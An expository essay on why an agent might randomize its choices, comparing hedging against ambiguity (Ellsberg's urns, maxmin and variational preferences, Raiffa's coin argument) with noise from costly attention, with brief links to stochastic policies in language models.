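# Random Policies as a Hedge Against Ambiguity or as Noise From Costly Attention

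## What a random policy is, and why expected utility gives no reason for one

A stochastic policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. An agent that follows one draws an action from those probabilities each time it chooses. People often behave as if they followed such rules. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which people who face the same question several times often give different answers, even with no feedback in between. Many AI systems literally follow stochastic policies. For example, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and a sampler picks one.

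One explanation for why an agent that cares about results would choose its action at random is that randomizing protects it against probabilities or rewards it cannot determine. Another is that choosing precisely takes attention or computation, and the agent's choices stay partly random because it uses less than full precision would require. Both explanations can produce exactly the same choice probabilities, so counting how often an agent picks each action does not show which is right.

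### Measuring how random a policy is

Take an agent with two actions, A and B, whose policy picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The entropy of this policy measures how spread out its probabilities are:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a and ln is the natural logarithm. The 90/10 policy has an entropy of about 0.33. A 50/50 policy has 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and a policy that always picks A has zero. Entropy doesn't depend on which action is more likely, so a policy that picks the worse action 90% of the time has the same entropy as one that picks the better action that often. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models under random rewards, similarly notes that low entropy means a model's continuations are predictable under its own probabilities, but they may still be wrong.

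Often the more useful comparison is with a default. A reference policy is the distribution over actions from which an agent starts, or to which its designers hold it close. In the training of language models it is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a policy π has moved from a reference policy ρ:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a)/ρ(a)]

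The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference are the same. The 90/10 policy has a divergence of 0.37 from a fair coin, but only 0.04 from a reference that already picks A 80% of the time. Its entropy is 0.33 in both cases. So how random an agent is and how far it has moved from its default are separate questions, and a low-entropy policy can be very close to a low-entropy reference.

A softmax policy weights each action by its reference probability times an exponential of its utility U(a), the number that stands for how good the action is:

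π(a) = ρ(a) exp(β U(a)) / Σ ρ(b) exp(β U(b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β sets the sharpness. Suppose A has utility 1 and B has utility 0:

| β | Chance of A when the reference is 50/50 | Chance of A when the reference is 20/80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

At β = 0 the agent follows its reference policy, and as β grows it gets closer to always taking the best action. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, treat β as a degree of rationality. Its inverse, 1/β, is then the utility that an agent gives up for each unit of divergence from the reference.

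### Why a coin flip cannot raise expected utility

Suppose the agent has settled on a probability for everything that might happen. Each action then has an expected utility EU(a), its average utility over the possible outcomes, and the policy as a whole has

EU(π) = Σ π(a) EU(a)

A policy's expected utility is an average of the actions' expected utilities, weighted by the probability of choosing each action, so it cannot exceed that of the best action. Always choosing the best action therefore does at least as well as any mixture. Ortega and colleagues note that expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. A mixture does equally well only if every action it might choose is tied for best.

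In *Why Be Random?* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Icard gives the example of a driver at a stop sign who sees that the intersection is empty. Driving through would save time and brake wear but risk a fine. If the fine counts as a loss of 20 and the chance of a hidden patrol officer is one in ten, driving through has an expected loss of 2. Stopping has a loss of 1.1. Flipping a fair coin to decide has an expected loss of 1.55, halfway between the two, and no bias of the coin can bring it below 1.1.

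Icard also states the general condition, which is that no random policy beats the best deterministic one if the valuation of policies is convex. A valuation is convex if a mixture of policies is never worth more than the weighted average of their separate values. Expected utility is the borderline case in which the two are always equal. Anyone who thinks an agent has a strict reason to randomize, beyond breaking ties, therefore has to say where the valuation stops being convex. Both explanations of random choice involve a valuation that is not convex. If randomizing is a hedge against ambiguity, the agent does not value uncertainty by a plain average. If it is noise from costly attention, the valuation includes a penalty for precision that is not proportional to the action probabilities.

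There are also reasons to randomize that involve neither ambiguity nor costly attention. One is that an opponent may learn the policy before moving. In rock-paper-scissors, if you favour rock, an opponent who knows your probabilities can gain by playing paper, so the safe policy is to play each move with probability one third. The argument for deterministic policies assumed that the state of the world does not depend on the policy, but here the state includes the opponent's move, which does.

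Poor memory is the other, and it seems to me-free of any adversary at all.

A forgetful agent can do better by randomizing, even without an opponent. Icard's driver now meets 35 stop signs, and the wear from stopping compounds, so stopping K times causes a loss of 1.1 to the power K. Always stopping gives a loss of 28.1. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs, for an average loss of 27.1, but a driver who cannot remember earlier signs cannot carry it out. Skipping each sign with probability 0.1 gives an average loss of about 27.4, which is lower than the loss from always stopping or always skipping.

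*Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), gives a starker example. An agent walks a short corridor of three positions that all look alike to it, and in the middle one the controls for left and right are swapped. Each step gives a reward of −1. The expected total is below −44 if the agent goes right 95% of the time, below −82 if it goes left 95% of the time, and about −11.6 if it goes right 59% of the time. This total is still an ordinary expected utility, but the agent uses the same probability at every step, and the total is not a linear function of that probability.

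### The urn, and what ambiguity is

A small example is enough to compare the two main explanations. An urn holds red and black balls, and someone will draw one at random. The agent bets on a color and receives 1 if that color comes up and 0 otherwise. It knows that the chance of red, p, lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and it knows nothing else about p. A policy here is a single number r, the probability of betting on red, and its expected utility is

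r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

For any fixed value of p, this is a straight line in r. If p is 0.6, betting on red yields 0.6, betting on black yields 0.4, and a fair coin yields 0.5. If p is 0.5, every policy yields 0.5.

Not knowing p does not by itself change this. An agent that treats all values between 0.3 and 0.7 as equally likely can average them to get 0.5, then choose as if it knew p was 0.5. An agent that suspects red is more likely gets an average above 0.5 and bets on red. In either case, expected utility is still linear in r, so the coin adds nothing. The coin can only matter to an agent that does not reduce the range to one number.

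Many people seem not to do so. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked readers to imagine two urns of 100 balls each. Urn I holds red and black balls in an entirely unknown ratio. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A correct bet wins $100. He then put four questions:

- Would you rather bet on red or on black from Urn I?
- Would you rather bet on red or on black from Urn II?
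- Would you rather bet on red from Urn I or on red from Urn II?
- Would you rather bet on black from Urn I or on black from Urn II?

The typical respondent is indifferent in the first two questions and picks Urn II in the other two. No probability of red in Urn I fits these answers. Preferring red from Urn II implies that the chance of red in Urn I is below one half, and preferring black from Urn II implies that it is above one half. A small minority prefer Urn I both times, which is also inconsistent with any single probability.

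Ellsberg's evidence was informal, gathered by asking around under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". It carries weight because many respondents kept to their answers after he showed them the conflict. One of them was the statistician L. J. Savage, even though these answers violate his own axioms for expected utility with personal probabilities. The reluctance to bet on Urn I shrank somewhat but did not go away when Ellsberg supposed that the respondent had already drawn one red and one black ball from it, so the pattern does not depend on total ignorance.

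Ellsberg called the difference between the urns ambiguity. He said it depends on the amount, reliability and consistency of the information behind a probability judgment. Someone may judge red and black equally likely in both urns and still have far less confidence in the judgment about Urn I. Today, ambiguity means uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are not known, and an agent's set of priors contains every probability distribution it regards as possible. For the example urn, this set contains every p from 0.3 to 0.7.

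### Two explanations of a random bet

Suppose an observer sees an agent bet on red about half the time and on black the other half.

The agent may be hedging, which means combining its options so that the result depends less on which prior is true. A fixed bet on either color does poorly if the urn holds mostly the other, but an agent that picks its color with a fair coin wins with probability one half whatever the urn holds. If the agent ranks policies by how they do under the least favorable prior (maxmin expected utility), the coin can look strictly better than either color. Ellsberg remarked in a footnote that people free to choose both color and urn could flip a coin for the color in Urn I, and that this might affect their choices. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, credits the decision theorist Howard Raiffa with using the coin to criticize ambiguity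 aversion, since a person who can flip one seems to have no reason to avoid the unknown urn. On this account the agent randomizes deliberately and would rather keep the coin than commit to a color.

The agent may instead be saving effort. Suppose it could look into the urn and count, but counting is tedious and the stakes are small, so it takes a quick look and bets on a rough impression. Over many such bets, its choices follow the contents of the urns only loosely, and they look random to an outsider who knows the contents. The theory of rational inattention describes an agent that chooses how closely to look, weighing better bets against the effort of looking. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the computational version with a huge, unsorted pile of straws from which someone has to pick the longest. Measuring them all would take too long, so the sensible procedure is to draw straws at random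 until one is long enough. Such an agent tolerates some randomness only because precision takes effort, and would give it up if precision took none.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues similarly divide the economic literature into models in which choice varies involuntarily (because tastes shift or people make mistakes) and models in which people randomize on purpose. Costly attention fits a little awkwardly into that division, because the agent accepts errors in advance by choosing how careful to be, but does not want any of them.

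### What the agent would lose without the randomness

The practical question is what would happen if someone removed the randomness and made the agent always take the most probable action under its policy, which is called greedy choice. This might remove protection against ambiguity, or it might only remove errors.

The hedger loses a guarantee when its coin is removed. With the coin, it wins half the time in every possible urn. Whoever removes the coin also has to pick a color, say red, because the coin gives neither color the higher probability. The agent then wins 70% of the time if the urn is favorable and only 30% if it is not, and it cannot tell which urn it faces. The economizer does better without its randomness. Suppose the urn is 70% red and an agent that glances at it bets on red six times in ten. It wins 54% of its bets, but would win 70% if it always bet on red. However, somebody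 may have to do extra work to get this precision, for instance by running the agent many times to find its most frequent bet.

The question is harder for an AI system, because at least two more things make its policies random. The first is exploration during training. An agent can't learn what an action is worth without trying it, so Sutton and Barto generally require that a policy in training never become deterministic. Icard points out that an ideal planner could schedule its experiments without any randomness, but working out that schedule is usually intractable, and adding noise takes much less computation. In language models the noise tends to disappear on its own, because training reinforces whatever has succeeded so far. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps,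 by which point it had stopped exploring. For this reason, *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that developers monitor and control entropy throughout training.

Some of the randomness that developers add in training is meant to be temporary and some is not. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes two uses of the KL divergence. A penalty for moving too far from the previous version of the policy only steadies training, whereas a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy changes the objective. The optimum of this changed objective is a softmax policy around the reference, which stays random as long as the reference is random.

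The second source is imitation. A language model first learns to predict text by many authors, and where they differ, the best prediction is a spread of probabilities. If 60% of the people in its training text bet on red and 40% on black, a good predictor gives red a probability of 0.6, even if each person was certain of their color and would have made the same bet again the next day. The model's entropy in this case comes from disagreement between people, none of whom was hedging and perhaps none of whom was careless.

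## Why an ambiguity-averse agent can prefer to flip a coin

An agent that boils the urn's range down to one number has no use for a coin, so a model of the hedger has to keep the whole range and still rank the policies somehow. The best-known way to do this is maxmin expected utility. The agent works out an option's expected utility under every prior in its set, then judges the option by the lowest figure:

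V(f) = min E_p[u(f)], taken over all priors p in C

Here f is an act (an option whose result depends on the state of the world), u is the utility function and C is the set of priors. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; journal version 1989) derived this rule from a few axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They explain Ellsberg's answers by supposing that someone facing the unknown urn has too little information to form a single prior, so considers several and takes the worst into account.

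In the urn with a chance of red between 0.3 and 0.7, a bet on either color could be worth as little as 0.3. A fair coin between the two is worth 0.5 under every prior, so the maxmin agent strictly prefers the coin. For any other probability r of betting on red, the lowest expected utility is

- 0.3 + 0.4r if r is below one half (the worst prior is then p = 0.7)
- 0.7 − 0.4r if r is above one half (the worst prior is then p = 0.3)

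Plotted against r, this rises in a straight line to a peak at one half, then falls in a straight line. A single prior gives one straight line, which is never higher in the middle than at both ends, but the minimum of several lines can be. Icard's condition for randomizing to be useless therefore doesn't hold for the hedger.

### The axiom behind the hedge

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion, an agent who is indifferent between two acts finds any mixture of them at least as good as either. The mixing happens state by state. For example, a bet on red pays 1 if the ball is red and 0 if it is black, and a bet on black does the reverse, so a half-and-half mixture gives a 50% chance of 1 whichever ball is drawn.

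Maxmin agents satisfy this. Under any one prior, the mixture's expected utility is the average of the two acts' expected utilities. The worst prior for red is p = 0.3 and the worst for black is p = 0.7, so no single prior is worst for both. The mixture's worst-case expected utility is therefore higher than the average of the two acts' worst-case expected utilities.

To make room for this axiom, Gilboa and Schmeidler had to weaken another. Expected utility theory has an independence axiom, by which mixing two acts with the same third act never changes their ranking. Take the maxmin agent, who is indifferent between red and black, and mix each bet half-and-half with black. The red bet turns into the fair coin, while the black bet stays as it was. Independence would require the agent to be indifferent between a guarantee of 0.5 and a guarantee of 0.3. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the axiom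 ignores hedging, and they keep it only for mixtures with constant acts, which pay the same in every state and so can't offset anything. (Mix either bet half-and-half with a sure 0.5 and the guarantee is 0.4 in both cases, so the tie survives.)

The other axioms are routine: the agent can rank all acts consistently, small changes in probability do not cause jumps in the ranking, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms exactly when the maxmin rule represents them for some utility function and some set of priors. The set of priors is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all acts.

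This set is inferred from the agent's choices, though, and may not match what the agent thinks is possible. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, point out that its size can also be read as the agent's attitude, with a larger set meaning more caution. Someone who knows only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7 might act as if it lay between 0.4 and 0.6. The coin would then improve the guarantee by 0.1 instead of 0.2.

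### Raiffa's criticism, and how it changed sides

Raiffa argued in 1961 that anyone with a coin can turn Ellsberg's unknown urn into the known one, and that Ellsberg's respondents were therefore making a mistake. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, gives an everyday version of the argument. You can bet on either finalist in the football World Cup and win $100 if you are right, but you have no idea of the odds. If you toss a fair coin to pick the team, you have a 50% chance of backing the winner, whichever team that turns out to be.

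*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) sharpens the argument by making the known urn slightly worse. That urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the unknown urn holds 100 balls that are green or yellow. People can bet on white, green or yellow. White wins 49% of the time. Tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow wins 50% of the time, whatever the unknown urn contains. Many people still bet on white, though if they have a coin, tossing it gives them a better chance of winning in every state.

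Ellsberg replied in his doctoral dissertation that Raiffa had changed the problem, which seems fair, since the original questions fixed the color and left no choice for a coin toss to settle. Raiffa's argument also proves less than he wanted. It shows that a person with a coin need not avoid the unknown urn, but leaves open whether tossing the coin is better than a fixed bet on red. Suppose a respondent accepts Raiffa's reasoning and values the coin toss as highly as the known urn, but still thinks a fixed bet on red from the unknown urn is worse than the known urn. That respondent strictly prefers tossing the coin to naming a color.

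*Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, by Dean and Ortoleva, says that economists since Schmeidler (1989) have used a preference for mixing bets to capture uncertainty aversion. Kuzmics and colleagues remark that one can regard ambiguity aversion as a preference for randomization. In Saito's model, an ambiguity-averse agent will pay no premium to bet on an urn with known proportions of colors over one with unknown proportions, if the agent may choose which color to bet on and is sure that choosing by coin flip removes the uncertainty. Someone who willingly bets on the unknown urn may therefore still be averse to ambiguity, because they may be using a coin to choose the color.

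However, the agent has to be sure that the coin provides a hedge. Raiffa's calculation works out the coin's value separately for each ball that could be drawn. This is natural if the coin lands after the ball is drawn, but the decision maker that Akita and Nakamura describe gets no hedge from a coin that lands first. The calculation also assumes that the agent values a known 50% chance of winning at half of a sure win. Dean and Ortoleva find that if people distort known probabilities too, a preference for hedging no longer guarantees Ellsberg's pattern, because they may be even more pessimistic about the known urn than about the unknown one.

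### A larger prize on black

When the prizes are equal, the hedger randomizes 50/50, and so does an agent that can't tell the bets apart or isn't trying. We can tell the hedger from the others if the prize for a correct bet on black rises to 2 while the prize on red stays at 1.

Betting on red still guarantees only 0.3. Betting on black is worth 2(1 − p), which is at least 0.6. A policy that bets on red with probability r is worth

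r × p + (1 − r) × 2(1 − p) = 2(1 − r) + p(3r − 2)

At r = 2/3 the term with p vanishes, so the policy is worth 2/3 under every prior. With a higher r, the policy is worth less than 2/3 when red is unlikely, and with a lower r, it is worth less than 2/3 when red is likely. The hedger therefore bets on red with probability 2/3, even though the prize on black is twice as large.

Compare a softmax agent with β = 1, a 50/50 reference policy and an even prior (p = 0.5). It values red at 0.5 and black at 1.0, and bets on black with probability 0.62. Here is what each policy is worth for three values of p:

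| Policy | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Always black | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Hedger (red 2/3, black 1/3) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Softmax, β = 1 (red 0.38, black 0.62) | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The hedger moves towards the smaller prize because it wants the same expected payoff whichever ball comes out. If the ball is red, the policy pays 1 with probability r. If the ball is black, it pays 2 with probability 1 − r. For the expected payoffs to be equal, the agent has to bet on red twice as often as on black. In general, if red pays 1 and black pays y, the equalizing probability of betting on red is y/(1 + y), which rises with y.

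The hedger's average payoff is the same for every urn, but any single bet still pays 0, 1 or 2. The probability that it pays 0 is between 43% and 57%, depending on the urn.

Here the hedge also raises the guarantee only from 0.60 to 0.67, and it gives up 0.33 if the urn is even and 0.73 if red has a chance of only 0.3.

### Actions that the hedger never takes

The hedger gives no probability to an action that is worse than another in every state. Suppose we add a third bet to the original urn with equal prizes, a bet on red with a fee of 0.1. It pays 0.9 if the ball is red and −0.1 if it is black, so it is worse than the plain bet on red by 0.1 in either state. If a policy gives this bet probability w, moving that probability to the plain bet raises the policy's expected utility by 0.1w under every prior. The lowest of these expected utilities also rises by 0.1w, so the best policy has w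 = 0.

A softmax agent, by contrast, takes the bet with the fee 31% of the time when β = 1, the prior is even and the reference policy gives the three bets equal weight. Any softmax policy gives some probability to every action its reference policy might take, however bad the action is.

Kuzmics and colleagues note that most models of ambiguity aversion, like maxmin, are monotone, meaning that the agent never chooses an act if another available act is better in every state. The same reasoning rules out an act that is worse in every state than a mixture of other acts. In their urns, no single bet is better than white in every state, but tossing the coin is, so a maxmin agent that can toss the coin never bets on white.

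The hedger also does not need a coin when one action is best under every prior in its set. If the prize on black rises again, to 2.4, black is worth at least 0.72 and red at most 0.70, so any mixture is worth less than black under every prior, and the agent always bets on black. As the prize on black rises from 1 to 7/3 (about 2.33), the hedger's probability of betting on black falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and above 7/3 it jumps to 1. The softmax agent's probability rises smoothly from 0.50 to 0.66 over the same range. Someone who can vary the prizes can therefore tell the two agents apart, which they could not do by watching a single bet.

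An action can make flipping a coin useless even if it isn't the best action for every value of p. Suppose the prizes are equal again, but the agent can also take a sure payment of 0.55. If p is 0.7, betting on red is better than the payment. But no mixture of bets guarantees more than 0.5, and mixing the bets with the payment guarantees less than 0.55, so the agent takes the payment.

### A game against nature

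The statistician Abraham Wald recommended the same rule well before Ellsberg's urns. He treated a statistical decision as a game against an imaginary opponent, Nature, and looked for the policy that minimizes the largest expected loss. Gilboa and Schmeidler quote his 1950 view that such a minimax solution is generally "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. Minimizing the largest loss is the same as maximizing the lowest utility, so their axioms lead to Wald's criterion.

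The game also explains why the agent mixes. With a prize of 2 on black, let Nature choose p between 0.3 and 0.7 after learning the agent's policy. Nature sets p to 0.7 if the agent always bets on black and to 0.3 if the agent always bets on red. The agent's expected payoff is independent of p only when it bets on red with probability r = 2/3. Nature can hold the agent's expected payoff to 2/3 by setting p = 2/3, where both bets are worth the same and no policy does better than any other. The same logic applies in rock-paper-scissors, but here the opponent is hypothetical and serves only to compute the payoff the agent can guarantee.

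As an alternative to Wald's cautious criterion, Savage suggested minimizing the largest regret, meaning the gap between what a policy yields and what the best policy for the true p would have yielded. Gilboa and Schmeidler say that their result does not concern this rule. In the urn example, always betting on black causes a regret of at most 0.1 (at p = 0.7), whereas always betting on red causes a regret of up to 1.1 (at p = 0.3). The policy that balances the two regrets bets on red only one time in twelve. Both rules randomize to protect against an unknown p, but Wald's favors red and Savage's strongly favors black. So knowing that an agent is hedging isn't enough to predict which way its probabilities will lean. One also has to know whether it is hedging against a low result or a missed opportunity.

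### Charging for bad priors

Under maxmin, a prior counts fully if it is in the set and not at all otherwise, so the set's exact boundary can determine the whole policy. In the last example, the range includes a 0.70 chance of red but not 0.71. If it ended at 0.66 instead, black would be best under every prior, and the agent would always choose black rather than flip a coin.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) generalized the rule in a way that allows for softer edges. In their variational preferences, the agent ranks acts by

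V(f) = min { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }

where the minimum is over all priors and c(p) is a charge that is never negative. Strzalecki (2007), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes the usual reading of such formulas: Nature picks the prior that hurts the agent most, but has to pay for it, and implausible priors are expensive. If priors inside some set are free and all others infinitely expensive, the rule is maxmin. If the charge is θ times the KL divergence from a reference prior, the result is what the economists Hansen and Sargent call multiplier preferences. The number θ then measures how far the agent trusts its reference prior. An infinite θ means complete trust, and takes us back to expected utility.

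For the urn with a prize of 2 on black, take an even reference prior and let Nature choose any p from 0 to 1, at this charge. The minimum has a closed form, and maximizing it gives the agent's probability of betting on red as

r = (2 − θ ln 2)/3

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. When θ is close to zero, Nature can move almost for free and the agent bets on red two times in three, as the maxmin agent did. At θ = 1 it bets on red with probability 0.44, and at θ = 2 with probability 0.20. From about θ = 2.9 upwards, it trusts the reference prior enough to bet only on black. Hedging is now a matter of degree, and an agent with moderate doubts hedges moderately.

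At θ = 1.25, this agent bets on black with probability 0.62, the same as the softmax agent with β = 1, although this agent is guarding against a bad prior and the softmax agent is just imprecise. The two are related, because the softmax formula can also be derived using an adversary of this kind. In this example, they respond differently if the prize on black rises to 3. The softmax agent's probability of betting on black rises to 0.73, while the hedger's falls slightly to 0.59, because larger prizes give Nature more to gain from a bad prior but the penalty for choosing one stays the same.

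### Why not settle on one prior?

A Bayesian would tell the agent to commit to a single prior. If nothing in the evidence favors red over black, the agent should treat p as 0.5, bet on black for the prize of 2, and expect 1.0 instead of the mixture's 0.67. The maxmin agent's mixture does better than a bet on black only if p is above 2/3, which is the top twelfth of the range from 0.3 to 0.7. It seems odd to reject the bet on black because of such a small part of the range.

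One reason not to simply treat p as 0.5 is that an agent may have no good way to choose a single prior. Strzalecki points out that similar probabilistic models can be hard to tell apart statistically, so full confidence in any one of them may be too strong an assumption, even for an ideally rational agent. Choosing 0.5 is then a convention for getting rid of the problem, and the evidence supports 0.5 no more than 0.6.

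Bayesians also argue that an agent that departs from a single prior will be worse off somewhere. Their usual example is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one at a time but that together are certain to lose it money. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, a forum post, presents a decision method that reproduces Ellsberg's pattern and argues that the method cannot be money-pumped. Even if this is right, it shows only that such a method can be safe from exploitation, which is a fairly weak requirement.

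*Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) shows that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximizing expected utility under some prior, even when using the minimax rule. Within a single decision problem, a Bayesian could therefore make the same choices as the hedger. In the urn example, a Bayesian who believed that p was exactly 2/3 would value red and black equally at the prize of 2, and could bet on red two times in three without lowering their expected utility.

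The prior that the hedger appears to use changes with the prizes. When both prizes are 1, the hedger acts like a Bayesian with p = 1/2. When the prize on black is 2, it acts like one with p = 2/3, even though the balls are the same. As a description of belief this would be absurd, because it treats black as less likely just because black pays more. But the hedger doesn't claim to believe that p is 2/3. That figure is the prior under which the best expected payoff available from these two bets is lowest, so it depends on what the bets pay.

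So the disagreement is about whether a poor result under one plausible prior should count for more than a good result under another, not about coherence. In the urn with equal prizes, this matters little, because a Bayesian with an even prior loses nothing by tossing the coin but sees no point in it. With a prize of 2 on black, the same Bayesian sees tossing the coin as giving up 0.33 in expected payoff to raise the guarantee by only 0.07. Whether this is prudent depends on how bad it would be to end up with 0.60.

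## When randomizing gives no protection against ambiguity

In the urn with equal prizes, the fair coin guarantees 0.5 only if p stays the same however the coin lands. Suppose the worst prior applies after the toss. If the coin picks red, the worst p is 0.3, so the bet is worth 0.3. If the coin picks black, the worst p is 0.7, so that bet is also worth 0.3. The agent therefore gets the same value as it would without the toss.

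For a policy π, the two ways of working out the guarantee are

- worst prior before the draw: min Σ π(a) E_p[u(a)], with one minimum over p for the whole sum
- worst prior after the draw: Σ π(a) min E_p[u(a)], with a separate minimum for each action

The first figure is never lower than the second, because it applies a single p to all the actions rather than the worst p for each. The second is a weighted average of fixed numbers (0.3 and 0.3 here), so randomizing can only break ties for the hedger, as it does for an agent with a single prior.

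Suppose a dealer who wants the agent to lose fills the urn and may choose any p from 0.3 to 0.7. If he has to fill it before the coin toss, he can't push the agent's chance of winning below one half, even if he knows the agent will use a fair coin. If he can see the result of the toss and then swap the balls, he can push that chance down to 0.3. So the agent can publish its policy, but it has to hide the result of the toss until the dealer has finished.

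Most urns have no dealer, and a toss can't change balls that are already in the urn, so betting on the color the coin picks wins half the time for every p. An agent might still value the toss at 0.3 because it considers the two results separately. The toss will leave it with a bet on either red or black at unknown odds, and it likes neither bet. Saito considers both ways of valuing the toss legitimate, but thinks considering the results separately makes more sense if the ball's color is determined after the toss.

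Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, defend the second way with a ticket that pays $10 if the coin lands heads and the ball is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. On one view, the coin determines which color to bet on, which removes the ambiguity from a bet on the urn. On the other, the ball determines which side of the coin to bet on, which adds ambiguity to a fair bet on the coin. Someone averse to ambiguity might like the ticket on the first view and dislike it on the second. Monet and Vergopoulos call the two orders equally plausible and note that many decision problems do not specify one.

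For an ordinary coin and an ordinary urn, this seems to give the second view too much credit. The ticket wins with probability one half whatever the urn holds, so any objection to it must be about something other than the chance of winning, such as being left with an unattractive bet after the toss. The second view is clearly right, though, if the urn's contents may depend on how the coin lands.

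### Trusting the coin only partly

Saito's model allows for agents in between. His agent ranks sets of available bets, and values a set A at

U(A) = max { δ V(mixture) + (1 − δ) Σ π(a) V(a) }

where the maximum is over all policies π and V is the maxmin value. "Mixture" means the state-by-state mixture of the bets, which is worth 0.5 for a fair coin. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of belief that its randomizing removes the ambiguity. In our urn the coin is worth

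0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ) = 0.3 + 0.2δ

With δ = 1/2, this is 0.4. Raiffa's argument assumes δ = 1.

Saito works with sets of bets because people can randomize in their heads, where nobody can observe it. The belief δ can be measured by how much the agent values being free to pick the color. A fixed bet on red is worth 0.3 to this agent, a free choice of color is worth 0.4, and a bet with known even odds is worth 0.5. The free choice adds 0.1, which is half of the 0.2 difference between the fixed bet and the even-odds bet, so δ is one half.

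If such an agent can choose its color, it would pay a premium for the known urn of (1 − δ) times half the width of its range for p. With δ = 1/2 and a range from 0.3 to 0.7, the premium is 0.1. An agent that sees no hedge in randomizing (δ = 0) and has a narrower range, from 0.4 to 0.6, would also pay 0.1. An experimenter can tell them apart by fixing the color in advance. The first agent will then pay 0.2, because it can no longer hedge by randomizing, while the second will still pay 0.1.

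How much trust the agent needs depends on the prizes. If they are equal, any δ above zero makes the coin better than a fixed color. If the prize on black is 2, the hedging policy bets on red two times in three. Each unit of probability moved from black to red raises the guarantee by 0.1 if the coin works. If it does not work, each unit lowers the guarantee by 0.3, because a bet on red guarantees 0.3 and a bet on black 0.6. The agent therefore hedges only if 0.1δ exceeds 0.3(1 − δ), which means δ must be above 3/4. If δ is lower, for example 1/2, the agent always bets on black.

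Half trusting a coin is a little hard to interpret, since p either can depend on the toss or can't. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, offer a more concrete version. Their agent believes that Nature has already chosen a scenario, which is a set of priors, and will choose a prior from that set after the agent moves. Suppose our urn has two scenarios, a low one with p between 0.3 and 0.5 and a high one with p between 0.5 and 0.7. In the low scenario, the bet is worth 0.3 if the coin picks red and 0.5 if it picks black, because p can't rise above 0.5. The average is 0.4. In the high scenario, the two values swap, so the average is still 0.4.

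So the coin removes the ambiguity about which scenario holds but not the ambiguity within that scenario, and it works better when the scenarios are narrower. The coin would be worth 0.5 if each scenario were a single value of p, and 0.3 if the only scenario were the whole range.

### Where the model puts the coin

Gilboa and Schmeidler state their axiom of uncertainty aversion in Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann's framework, in which an act assigns each state a lottery with known odds. Here the coin is part of the prize, so in effect it lands after the draw. Savage's framework has no lotteries with given odds. Everything uncertain is part of the state of the world, so an urn and a coin together have four states: heads and red, heads and black, tails and red, and tails and black.

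Whether an ambiguity-averse agent wants to randomize can depend on the modeling framework. Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, studied agents with non-additive beliefs, whose weights on events need not add up to one. For example, an agent might give red and black a weight of 0.3 each and leave the remaining 0.4 unassigned. Such agents may strictly prefer randomizing if the model treats the coin they flip as an objective lottery. If the model treats the coin as part of the state, they are indifferent to randomizing, unless they strictly prefer one randomizing device to another with the same probabilities.

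The value of Monet and Vergopoulos's ticket depends on the order in which the agent does two calculations, even though the agent's beliefs about the urn stay the same. If the coin resolves first, the agent works out the weight of winning for each side of the coin, finds 0.3 for both heads and tails, and averages them to get 0.3. If the ball resolves first, the agent finds a 50% chance of winning whether the ball is red or black, so the ticket is worth 0.5.

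The link between ambiguity aversion and a preference for randomizing therefore comes partly from the formalism. But putting the coin into the state doesn't always destroy the hedge. Consider a maxmin agent with a set of priors over the four states. If the coin is fair and independent of the ball under every prior, the toss still wins with probability one half in the worst case. If the set also contains a prior under which red has probability 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails, an agent that bets on red after heads and black after tails is guaranteed only 0.3. The hedge therefore depends on whether the agent takes such a correlation between coin and ball seriously. It should if a dealer is watching the coin, but it has little reason to if the coin and the urn are just sitting on the same table.

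### Wanting to flip again

Even an agent that fully trusts the coin will want to toss again if it selects red. The agent valued the toss at 0.5 but now holds a bet that it values at 0.3. It would value another toss at 0.5, but the next result will be no more attractive than the first. Kuzmics and colleagues describe this loop as one reason why someone who understands Raiffa's argument might keep wanting another toss and eventually settle for the known 49% chance of winning by betting on white in their urns.

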